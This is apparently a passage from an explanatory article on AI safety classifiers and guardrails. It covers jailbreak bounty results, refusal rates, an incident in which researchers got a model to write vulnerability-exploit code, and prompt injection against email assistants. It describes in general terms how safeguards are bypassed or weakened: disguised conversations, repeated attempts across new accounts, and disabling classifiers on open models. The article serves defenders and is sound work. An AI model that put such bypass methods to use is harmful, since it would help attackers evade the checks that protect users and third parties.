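These tests measured each company's safeguards as a whole. OpenAI had added classifiers that read GPT-5.6 Sol's internal activity. Classifiers probably account for much of Sol's result, because the model itself refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of hacking jailbreaks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the same tests.

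Participants in Anthropic's public bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and none that was universal, according to SC World. Anthropic's automated attacks on mostly simple hacking tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release in June, after researchers at Amazon had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for everybody. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which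 blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding more often. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

### What helps the defender

A company that guards its own model against questions about weapons has several advantages over a developer who buys a filter for an email assistant.

| | Weapons questions to a company's own model | Email assistant with a bought-in filter |
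|---|---|---|
| What the classifier has to recognise | A narrow subject with few innocent uses | Any instruction that conflicts with the user's wishes |
| What the attacker needs | Many long, correct answers | One harmful tool call |
| What the defender can do after a block | Restrict or close the account | Block a sender, who can use another address |
| Who responds to a new attack | The company's own safeguards team | Usually the filter's vendor |

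A narrow subject helps because the defender can block doubtful requests without annoying many customers. This is harder for hacking than for biological weapons. Anthropic points out that professionals who test a client's defences do much the same things as criminals, and differ in who they are and whose permission they have. A classifier can't reliably tell this from the text, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The developer of an email assistant has much less room to do this, because forwarding documents and changing meetings are the assistant's ordinary work.

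The need for a long answer also helps the defender. The exchange classifier can check the text repeatedly as the model writes it, and disguising the text makes the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, it normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguised the conversation. They warn that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. A hijacked email assistant, by contrast, can do harm in a single tool call. Claude Code's auto mode checks such calls but still misses some harmful ones.

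Account bans make repeated attempts harder because the attacker has to keep getting new accounts. If the classifier had blocked half of the 660,000 queries in the institute's automated attack, and the provider had closed an account after every 100 blocks, the attacker would have used up 3,300 accounts. This is why the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations as well as checking each one. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 users have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which gives the company some time to look for such patterns.

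A stranger who emails the assistant has no account for the developer to suspend, and the developer may receive only a few of the messages the stranger sends to different companies. A developer is better off when its attackers are its own customers. A tutoring app, for example, can suspend a student who keeps trying to get the answers.

Retraining requires staff. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and it responded to Amazon's finding in about two weeks. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks. A small company can save successful attacks and report them to its vendor, but it may have to wait for an update. An update trained for all the vendor's customers may also not suit the company's traffic.

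Even the best-placed defender can protect only its own model. The UK institute points out that anyone who downloads an open model can switch off its extra classifiers. An attacker can also move to a commercial model with weaker safeguards. Strong classifiers on the most capable models are still useful because they can delay widespread misuse until society is better prepared.

### Jobs in an ordinary application

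A developer without these advantages can still use guardrails where a miss does little harm or another control backs them up. *Guardrails Gone Wild*, by Chamorro, head of security at the AI cloud company Together AI, lists uses that include filtering known attacks, removing personal data, constraining output, and raising alerts. Guardrail libraries commonly include a check for off-topic requests as well. Ordinary code does some of these jobs better.

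| Job | Best done by ordinary code | Where a classifier helps |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack patterns | Matching exact phrases and links | Recognising close rewordings |
| Personal data in outputs | Finding card numbers, email addresses and known passwords | Recognising an illness or a family problem |
| Off-topic requests | Offering a fixed menu of tasks | Judging the subject of free text |
| Format checks | Checking fields, lengths and permitted values | Rarely needed |
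| Alerts for investigation | Counting blocked attempts and unusual tool calls | Ranking conversations for a person to read |

Code is most clearly the better choice for checking format. If the assistant has to label each email "urgent", "normal" or "junk", a few lines of code can reject any other answer. A language model would be slower and could make mistakes. But code can't check whether "urgent" is the right label for an email.

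The choice between code and a classifier for detecting personal data depends on whether the data has a fixed form. Card numbers include a check digit, so code can distinguish most of them from other long numbers. No pattern covers every sentence that reveals a customer's illness, so a classifier is useful for detecting those sentences. It should only back up the permission filter that keeps other customers' records from the model.

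Chamorro suggests a *semantic filter* for known attacks. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with those for known attack phrases, and blocks the message if the similarity passes a threshold. This catches some rewordings that a list of banned words would miss. However, it can also block an innocent question about one of those attacks, and it has no examples of new kinds of attack to compare messages with.

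Off-topic requests suit a classifier because the errors are usually cheap, and even Schulhoff accepts narrow guardrails of this kind.

Alerts let a developer use a classifier without blocking anybody. A suspicious email could still reach the assistant, but security staff would be alerted and the policy engine would limit what the assistant can do. Real attacks are rare, so most individual alerts will be false. It therefore makes sense to group them by sender or account and look into clusters, such as ten alerts about one sender in an hour.

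### Is a guardrail like a web application firewall?

Red Hat compares guardrails to *web application firewalls*, programs that inspect requests before they reach a website and block those that look like known attacks. It considers these firewalls useful for covering holes in applications that nobody can properly secure, but no substitute for a secure application. Garraghan, whose company sells security testing, agrees in an interview with Help Net Security that no security professional should be comfortable relying on one as a critical defence.

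For the email assistant, a filter on incoming messages will stop many copied attacks, and a developer can add a rule for a new one within hours. A new attack may still get past the filter, so the limits on recipients and permissions have to work even when the filter fails.

Comparing a guardrail to a firewall overstates the guardrail's value in one respect. A firewall can protect a website while engineers repair the underlying flaw, but prompt injection has no equivalent repair. Developers can therefore best use the time a guardrail gives them to restrict the model's tools.

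The comparison with a firewall is too harsh for weapons questions, though. A website's owner can make the application safe without a firewall, but the owner of a model with dangerous knowledge can't make its answers harmless by removing a permission. The UK institute reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. Until it works well enough, a company that offers such a model to the public has to rely partly on classifiers, along with the model's own refusals and control over who gets access.
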